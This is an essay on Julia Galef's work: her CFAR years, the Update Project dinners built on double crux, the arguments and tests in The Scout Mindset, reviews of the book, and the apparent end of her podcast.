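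A man who had worked at CFAR for three years replied to the announcement by saying he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going. He wrote that some staff had not reliably put participants' interests first, though he thought this hadn't been a problem for at least 95% of them. He saw no reason to expect better now that people like Galef and Keys were gone. He gave no details, which makes the charge hard to assess or answer. After the November workshop, Salamon wrote that the old problems seemed to be gone as far as she could tell, though she was judging her own workshop. She said that exercises that used to leave many people feeling hurried or attacked had been replaced by a similar one, which participants liked best of all.

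### The Update Project

By 2017 Galef had moved from teaching techniques to bringing people together over particular questions. In *The Update Project*, she says the aim was to help decision-makers make their models, meaning their pictures of how some part of the world works, more accurate. Rationalists use "update" to mean revising a belief, and Galef liked the word because it makes changing your mind sound routine.

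Galef hosted dinners at which experts who disagreed compared their models in front of guests from technology, finance, government and the media. The guests had money or influence and wanted to use it well, but they weren't experts. She picked questions that thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about and whose answers affect what someone should do. Her questions included the prospects for superintelligent AI and whether ending mass incarceration was feasible or desirable.

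Her method came from double crux, which CFAR had developed. A crux is a belief that, if it changed, would change your view of the question in dispute. In the example that Galef and Wiblin used, one person thinks it is fine to eat animals and the other thinks it is wrong. The meat-eater looks for her crux and finds that she would change her mind if she learned that animals could suffer. The other person says that caging animals is wrong in principle. The meat-eater asks him whether it would still be wrong if the animals were just as happy in cages. If he says yes, they need to keep looking for a shared crux. If he says no, and adds that he wouldn't object to eating a creature that couldn't suffer, they have found a double crux. They can then look at the evidence on animal suffering, such as whether injured chickens choose feed with a painkiller in it, and whatever they conclude should also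 settle their argument about meat.

At her dinners, Galef kept the search for cruxes but dropped the aim of agreement. She asked people only to work out what each of them believed and where their models differed. She thought that people trying to persuade someone tend to miss the reasons for that person's belief, so their arguments don't address those reasons. She suspected that people would change more minds by trying to understand each other than by trying to persuade. She also wanted the dinners to be pleasant, and whiteboards would have made that harder.

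Wiblin hadn't tried double crux, but he was suspicious of it. He said that people build their gut judgments from countless experiences, so two people may disagree because their views of the world differ in "a thousand tiny ways", with no single difference explaining the disagreement.

Galef largely agreed. She said it was rare to find one belief that, if changed, would completely reverse both people's views, and that CFAR taught the simple case much as economists teach with simplified examples. She usually found several cruxes, each of which would make someone less confident. At a recent dinner, one guest had argued that technology companies' hold on people's attention was a serious threat to human happiness. Galef doubted the data linking apps to depression and anxiety, and said solid evidence would make her much more worried. They also disagreed about what counts as harm. She thought people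 who knew the facts and still chose to keep using an app weren't being hurt by it, while the guest thought technology had shaped people too much for their choices to prove anything.

This answer works well for disagreements that rest on a few major points, but less well for the kind Wiblin had in mind. An experienced investor may distrust a company because of hundreds of small cues that he can't list. If his host asks for a crux, he will probably offer one, but it may have little to do with his distrust, and refuting it won't change his mind. Galef's version handles this better than the original because a guest who isn't expected to change his mind can say he doesn't know where his view comes from.

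Later in the interview, Wiblin called Twitter dystopian but admitted that he read it every day. Galef said this was evidence against her belief that people limit the things that consistently make them unhappy.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the effective altruism movement, paid for her time and expenses. She had thought of the project herself and worked on it part-time as a contractor. She pointed out to Wiblin that the foundation vetted contractors much less strictly than grants, so its support is weak evidence that the project worked. She called the project community building more than research.

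Galef called the project "pretty much ideologically neutral" because she wasn't promoting particular answers. But she thought Holden Karnofsky supported it mainly to get influential people to engage seriously with topics close to effective altruism. The choice of topics matters even if the host is perfectly fair. A guest who spends an evening hearing two experts debate superintelligent AI will probably leave thinking it is a serious question, whichever expert was more convincing. Galef could have reduced this problem by letting the guests choose some of the questions.

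Galef hoped to have a loose community of a hundred influential people within five years. Its members would have heard the best arguments on the twelve most important issues for the future, revised their views and acted on them. She admitted that the connection between better discussions and better results was very indirect, so she might drop the work if a catastrophe seemed imminent.

Her advisory work for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, probably began later. She didn't mention it when she listed her current projects for Wiblin in 2017. The publisher's biography for her 2021 book mentions the work but not what she advised the company on.

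## The Scout Mindset and the end of the podcast

When Galef helped found CFAR, she assumed that people would reason better once they learned about cognitive biases and logical fallacies. She told Greenberg (2021), in *Scout and Soldier Mindsets*, an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, that this had been naive. People on internet forums constantly accuse each other of fallacies but rarely look for them in their own arguments. She came to think that most people lack the desire to find the truth more than they lack the skill.

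She made this case in *Why you think you're right*, a February 2016 talk at TEDxPSU that had about eight million views on TED's website by 2024. A soldier's job is to protect his own side and defeat the enemy, while a scout's job is to find out what is there. The scout may hope for a bridge across the river, but above all she wants to know whether there is one. Galef calls motivated reasoning, or judging evidence by whether one wants its conclusion to be true, "soldier mindset". She calls the motivation to see things as they are, not as one wishes they were, "scout mindset".

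Her main example was the Dreyfus affair. In 1894 French officers pieced together a torn-up memo and learned that someone was selling military secrets to Germany. They suspected Alfred Dreyfus, the only Jewish officer of his rank. They searched his apartment, found nothing, and decided that he must have hidden the evidence. Colonel Picquart, who was antisemitic himself, later discovered that the spying had continued while Dreyfus was in prison and that another officer's handwriting matched the memo much better. His superiors suggested that a second spy had learned to copy Dreyfus's writing, and Picquart needed ten years to clear him.

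The officers were wrong to treat an empty apartment as evidence of guilt, because an apartment full of German letters would then have to be evidence of innocence, which they would never have accepted. Galef attributes Picquart's different response to his desire for the truth, but he may also have had less of his reputation invested in the conviction than the officers who had built the case.

Galef also said in the talk that certain traits predict good judgment: curiosity, pride in testing one's beliefs, and a sense of self-worth that doesn't depend on being right. She added that these traits have little to do with IQ. The research on forecasting, which she relies on in her book, is more mixed. When Barbara Mellers and colleagues studied a large forecasting tournament in 2015, the most accurate forecasters were more open-minded than the others, but they also scored higher on intelligence and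 political knowledge. *Developing a psychological scale to measure scout mindset*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that no properly validated scale of the trait existed, so its author built two experimental ones.

Galef felt that her work at CFAR wasn't accomplishing as much as she wanted. After leaving, she spent five years on *The Scout Mindset*, which Penguin's imprint Portfolio published on 13 April 2021. While writing it, she read the research and gave up her earlier view that leaders must choose between being honest with themselves and looking confident.

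### What self-deception is for

The book begins with what soldiers gain, which Rob Bensinger summarises in the LessWrong post *Outline of Galef's "Scout Mindset"*. The emotional benefits are comfort, self-esteem and the morale to do hard things. Someone who struggles to learn French can protect his self-esteem by deciding that foreign languages don't matter. Even despair can be comforting, because if there is no hope, there is no need to try. Other benefits are social. People persuade others more easily when they have persuaded themselves, and they choose beliefs that make them look good or help them fit in with their friends.

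If soldier mindset does all this, people may already use the right amount of it. The economist Bryan Caplan calls this "rational irrationality": people deceive themselves when it helps them and see clearly when it matters. Galef told Greenberg that this was one of the best objections to her thesis, and that if it were true she would have little to offer.

She answers that people predictably misjudge this trade-off because they give too much weight to immediate rewards. They eat the cupcake now and regret it later. Deciding that you were right all along feels good at once, while the benefit of admitting a mistake comes later, when you avoid repeating it. One self-deception also leads to others. A man who overrates his own charm has to explain why women turn him down, so he decides that women are shallow. When people tell him otherwise, he decides that they are only being polite.

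This is a good argument that people deceive themselves too much, though it doesn't show by how much. It is weakest on politics, where a false belief does the believer almost no harm. Galef replies that honesty is a habit, and that someone who admits errors about politics will find it easier to admit them about a business or a relationship. But she also says that everyone is a scout about some things, such as the address of an appointment. If people can be honest about addresses all their lives and still be soldiers about politics, the habit can't spread very easily.

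Her last step is to get the same benefits honestly. She once spent a week telling herself she didn't need to apologise to a friend. Then she imagined how she would apologise if she had to, and realised the friend would be pleased. Once apologising seemed bearable, she could see that she ought to do it. In arguments, she consoles herself that conceding a point will make people trust her more next time.

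Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on Astral Codex Ten, found some of this advice "a little facile", since it often amounts to telling people to believe true things and feel good anyway. According to Bensinger's outline, Galef also argues that the studies linking self-deception to greater happiness are of terrible quality. If she is right, we can't tell from these studies whether self-deception makes people happier.

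### The double standard test

Galef compares motivated reasoning to a magician's trick called forcing. The magician lays out two cards and asks you to point to one. If you point to the left card, he says it is yours. If you point to the right one, he takes it away and leaves you with the left. You would notice the trick if you saw both versions, but you only see one.

Her remedy is the double standard test. Suppose a senator from your party has used public money for a family holiday, and you think that they all do it. You then picture the same headline with a senator from the other party and notice how you react. If you are now angry, party loyalty partly shaped your judgment. Galef insists on picturing the scene because it is easy to ask "Would I mind if he were a Democrat?" and answer "Of course" without checking. The test doesn't show which reaction was right, since you may have been too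 soft on your own senator or too hard on the imaginary one.

The book has four more tests of this kind. In the selective skeptic test, you consider how credible you would find a piece of evidence if it supported the other side. Internet Infidels' *Review of The Scout Mindset* considers this a variation of the double standard test. In the others, you consider what an outsider would do in your place, whether you would keep a view if people around you dropped it, and whether you would choose your present situation if you weren't already in it.

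Alexander thought these tests were among the book's few new ideas, and he tried one on himself. He believes in open debate, but when Harvard hosted a conference on the risks of home schooling, his first thoughts were about revenge. He then remembered that he was supposed to oppose this attitude.

He also found a limit to the selective skeptic test. If a friend says she saw a coyote in the California hills, he believes her, but if she says she saw a polar bear, he doesn't. He is right to treat the same witness differently, because polar bears don't live there. So a person who fails the test may be biased or may just have good reasons for thinking one conclusion less likely. The double standard test is safer because changing a senator's party usually changes nothing relevant.

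### The equivalent bet test

Galef's other main tool is an imagined bet that measures how confident someone is in a claim. She borrows an analogy from the psychologist Robert Kurzban, in which a company's press secretary says whatever sounds plausible, while its board makes decisions that can lose money. People mostly talk to themselves like press secretaries. To think like the board, a manager who says "our servers are secure" can imagine hiring a hacker and losing $1,000 if he breaks in within five hours. If the manager hesitates to take the bet, she is less sure than she sounded. Imagining the bet also forces her to define "secure."

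The equivalent bet test turns that hesitation into a number. Galef adapted it from the decision-making expert Douglas Hubbard, who, according to *Improve Your Estimations with the Equivalent Bet Test* (2019), had revived an idea from a 1975 paper. A New Yorker essay quoted in *Rational difficulties* (2021), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, gives her example of the claim that self-driving cars will be on the road within a year. You can try to win $10,000 either by betting on the claim or by blindly drawing a ball from an urn in which one ball is marked.

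You start with four balls, which gives a 25% chance of winning from the urn. If you would rather draw a ball than bet on the cars, your confidence in the cars is below 25%. With 24 balls, the chance is about 4%, so if you would rather bet on the cars, your confidence is above 4%. You keep changing the number of balls until you can't choose between the two bets. Galef couldn't choose at nine balls, so her confidence was one in nine, or about 11%. For claims you think are likely, you can mark more of the balls.

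The test works because both bets have the same prize. If *p* is your confidence and the urn holds *N* balls, you are choosing between a chance *p* and a chance 1/*N* of winning $10,000. However much you care about money, you should prefer the bet on the cars exactly when *p* is greater than 1/*N*.

The test is unreliable if the two prizes aren't worth the same to you. The urn bet pays today and the car bet pays in a year, so an impatient person will prefer the urn and give the cars too low a probability, unless she imagines both prizes arriving on the same day. Someone who uses the test to estimate his chance of losing his job would need the $10,000 more if he were out of work, so betting on losing the job will look better than it should.

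The test also adds no evidence. *How the equivalent bet test actually works*, another LessWrong post, points out that it helps people describe how confident they are but not decide how confident to be. Two people can use it honestly and arrive at 11% and 60%. Only results can show whose estimates to trust, so Galef pairs the test with calibration practice, including forty trivia questions on her website. If you give 20 answers at 75% confidence, about 15 should be right.

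The New Yorker writer got close to perfect calibration with practice. But a person who knows nothing can also be well calibrated by answering 50% to every true-or-false question, and people have little reason to adopt a soldier mindset about trivia. Galef catalogued the predictions of Spock, the subject of her Straw Vulcan talk, and found that the more confident he was, the more likely he was to be wrong.

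### Does knowledge make bias worse?

Galef argues that knowledge alone isn't enough, citing research by Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale. In 2012 Kahan and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 American adults on the risks of climate change. People with opposed cultural values disagreed more about those risks if they scored high on science and mathematics than if they scored low.

In 2017 Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff found the same pattern in a large national survey, where liberals and conservatives with more scientific knowledge were more divided on climate change. They found little such division on genetically modified food, so knowledge seems to be associated with polarisation only on subjects that are already political.

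Its cause is less certain. Bensinger's outline gives the book's claim as "learning more tends to make people more polarized", but these surveys compare different people at one time, so they can't show whether learning more polarizes a person. Kahan and colleagues also ran an experiment in which some people read a table of numbers about a skin cream and others read one about a ban on handguns. People who were good with numbers did well on the skin cream table, but on the handgun table they did much better when the right answer suited their politics. Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger sample in 2021 and didn't find that the most numerate people were the most biased. Alexander's polar bear is also relevant, because people who start with different beliefs can reasonably differ over which surprising result to check twice.

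Galef doesn't need the stronger claim. If educated people are no less biased than others, then education isn't the cure, and she can argue for motivation instead. But ruling out education doesn't show that people who want the truth more will agree more.

She is more persuasive on how to learn from opponents. A liberal who watches Fox News to hear the other side usually comes away disliking it more, since popular hosts play to their own audience. Galef recommends listening to people you already have something in common with. Jerry Taylor, a libertarian who argued on television that climate change was overblown, changed his mind after talking to a fellow libertarian who had run a hedge fund. The man used language Taylor already used, describing climate change as a risk that investors can't diversify away.

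### Founders who expected to fail

The most serious practical objection is that some people need illusions. Most start-ups fail, so a founder who sees the odds clearly may never begin, or may give up in the first bad month. A venture capitalist told Greenberg that founders have to believe completely in their companies.

Galef gives examples of founders who did not expect to succeed. Jeff Bezos estimated that about 10% of internet start-ups succeeded, then raised the figure to 30% for Amazon to account for his own talent and idea. He told early investors that they would probably lose their money, and they invested anyway. Elon Musk gave Tesla and SpaceX each about a 10% chance. Galef says such people are motivated by expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a bet pays $1,000 when a die lands on six and loses $1 otherwise, you will probably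 lose, but the bet is worth about $166 on average. For Bezos, success would be enormous, and failure was bearable because he thought that at 80 he would be proud of having tried.

She also distinguishes epistemic confidence, which is how sure you are that something is true, from social confidence, which is how self-assured you seem. Amazon's early investors remembered Bezos's energy and preparation, and didn't need him to be certain.

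These examples show that a founder can succeed without being certain of success, but not that realism helps or that overconfidence doesn't. Bezos and Musk are famous because they succeeded, and founders who gave themselves a 10% chance and failed are rarely interviewed about it. Even Bezos gave himself three times the usual odds, which looks modest only because he succeeded. Most founders are also more confident than these two were. When Arnold Cooper and colleagues surveyed almost 3,000 American entrepreneurs in 1988, 81% put their chances at seven in ten or better, and a third were certain of success. To find out whether this confidence helped them, someone would have to compare founders who had similar companies but different levels of confidence, including those who went bankrupt.

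Some people can also accept failure more easily than others. Musk told himself that he wouldn't be personally ruined if Tesla failed. Suppose a founder has a 10% chance of making $10 million and a 90% chance of losing her $200,000 in savings. She would gain $820,000 on average, but if those savings are all she has, she can understand the odds and still decline. Fooling her into taking the bet may help the economy but harm her.

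Galef admits that expected value doesn't motivate people from day to day, when they are working toward the next deadline or product launch. She thinks the calculation matters when they decide whether to start and when they look back. This is a better answer than pointing to famous names, because a founder then needs to face the odds only occasionally.

Galef's evidence that scout mindset helps people persuade others includes a study of law students in a mock trial, which Kling quotes in his review, *Drop Your Intellectual Defenses*. Students randomly assigned to a side came to believe that their side was right, and those who were more confident lost more often. Galef suggests that they had failed to prepare for the other side's arguments. In 2022, the psychologist Benjamin Lovett applied her framework to psychologists who assess clients for disabilities. He found it useful but doubted that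 scout mindset always makes people better advocates.

### Reviews

Galef's book got a warm reception. In *The book that changed how I think about thinking*, an interview for Vox, Matthews (2021) highlighted Galef's shift from teaching people about biases to encouraging curiosity. The political strategist Dominic Cummings claimed that tens of thousands of lives might have been saved if the British officials handling Covid had absorbed the book.

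Michael Shermer praised the book in the Wall Street Journal. A long extract in Skeptic's *The Scout Mindset* shows that he liked her proposal to replace "I was wrong" with "updating". When he interviewed her, he also asked whether someone who is right should be a soldier for the truth, a question that matters to the skeptics' movement. The book's best reply is its story about the Humane League, an animal rights group that used to picket laboratories. Its members never doubted their cause, but they checked their results, found that the pickets rarely worked, and switched to pressuring food companies, which helped far more animals.

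Alexander's main worry was whether anyone can learn this from a book. He wrote that facing one's mistakes is part of being a good person, and that personal growth is known to be hard. He thought Galef's solution was a kind of peer pressure, surrounding the reader with admirable people who changed their minds. One is the scientist Bethany Brookshire, who complained online that men addressed her as "Ms." in emails while women called her "Dr." After the post went viral, she checked her old emails, found that men had in fact used "Dr." more often, and published a correction. Such stories may well inspire people, but nobody seems to have followed up with Galef's readers. When she left CFAR, it had some data on its participants a year later.

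Kling, an economist, was more doubtful about the theory. Galef argues that soldier mindset suited our ancestors, who depended on one small group, and that modern people have more freedom to choose their work and friends. Kling suspects that it survives because a group that rewards loyalty and discourages dissent may outlast one in which everyone questions everything, even if its members see the world less clearly. If so, a scout may do well partly because the people around her are loyal soldiers, and advice that is good for one reader could be bad for a whole society. Kling offers no evidence for this, and in the Dreyfus affair the French army's loyalty put the wrong man in prison and left a spy free to continue.

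One of the readers in *Rational difficulties* objected on more political grounds that such advice makes individuals responsible for the failures of institutions. He doubted that most organisations reward people who express uncertainty. His objection partly applies to Galef's advice. An employee who tells her boss "I was wrong" needs a boss who won't punish her for it, and she can't get one by changing her own mindset.

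### The end of the podcast

Galef kept interviewing people while she promoted the book. On 23 December 2021 she released an episode with the economist Michael Faye about his organisation GiveDirectly, which gives poor people cash with no conditions. They discussed how long the benefits last, whether recipients work less and whether the money causes inflation. She released no new episodes in 2022 or later.

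Galef doesn't appear to have announced an end to the show or given a reason for it. In March 2026 the podcast's home page still had her welcome to new listeners and listed the Faye interview as the latest episode. The show had slowed down at least once before. According to My Podcast Data, episode 163 came out in July 2016. At one episode every two weeks, episode 247, with Michael Sandel, would have come out in the autumn of 2019, but it didn't appear until December 2020.

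She has done little public work since then and doesn't seem to have published a second book. In October 2022 Vox included her in its Future Perfect 50. The short profile, *Julia Galef thinks we should be more like scouts instead of soldiers* (2022), notes that she doesn't claim to have overcome the difficulties of acting rationally even in her own life.
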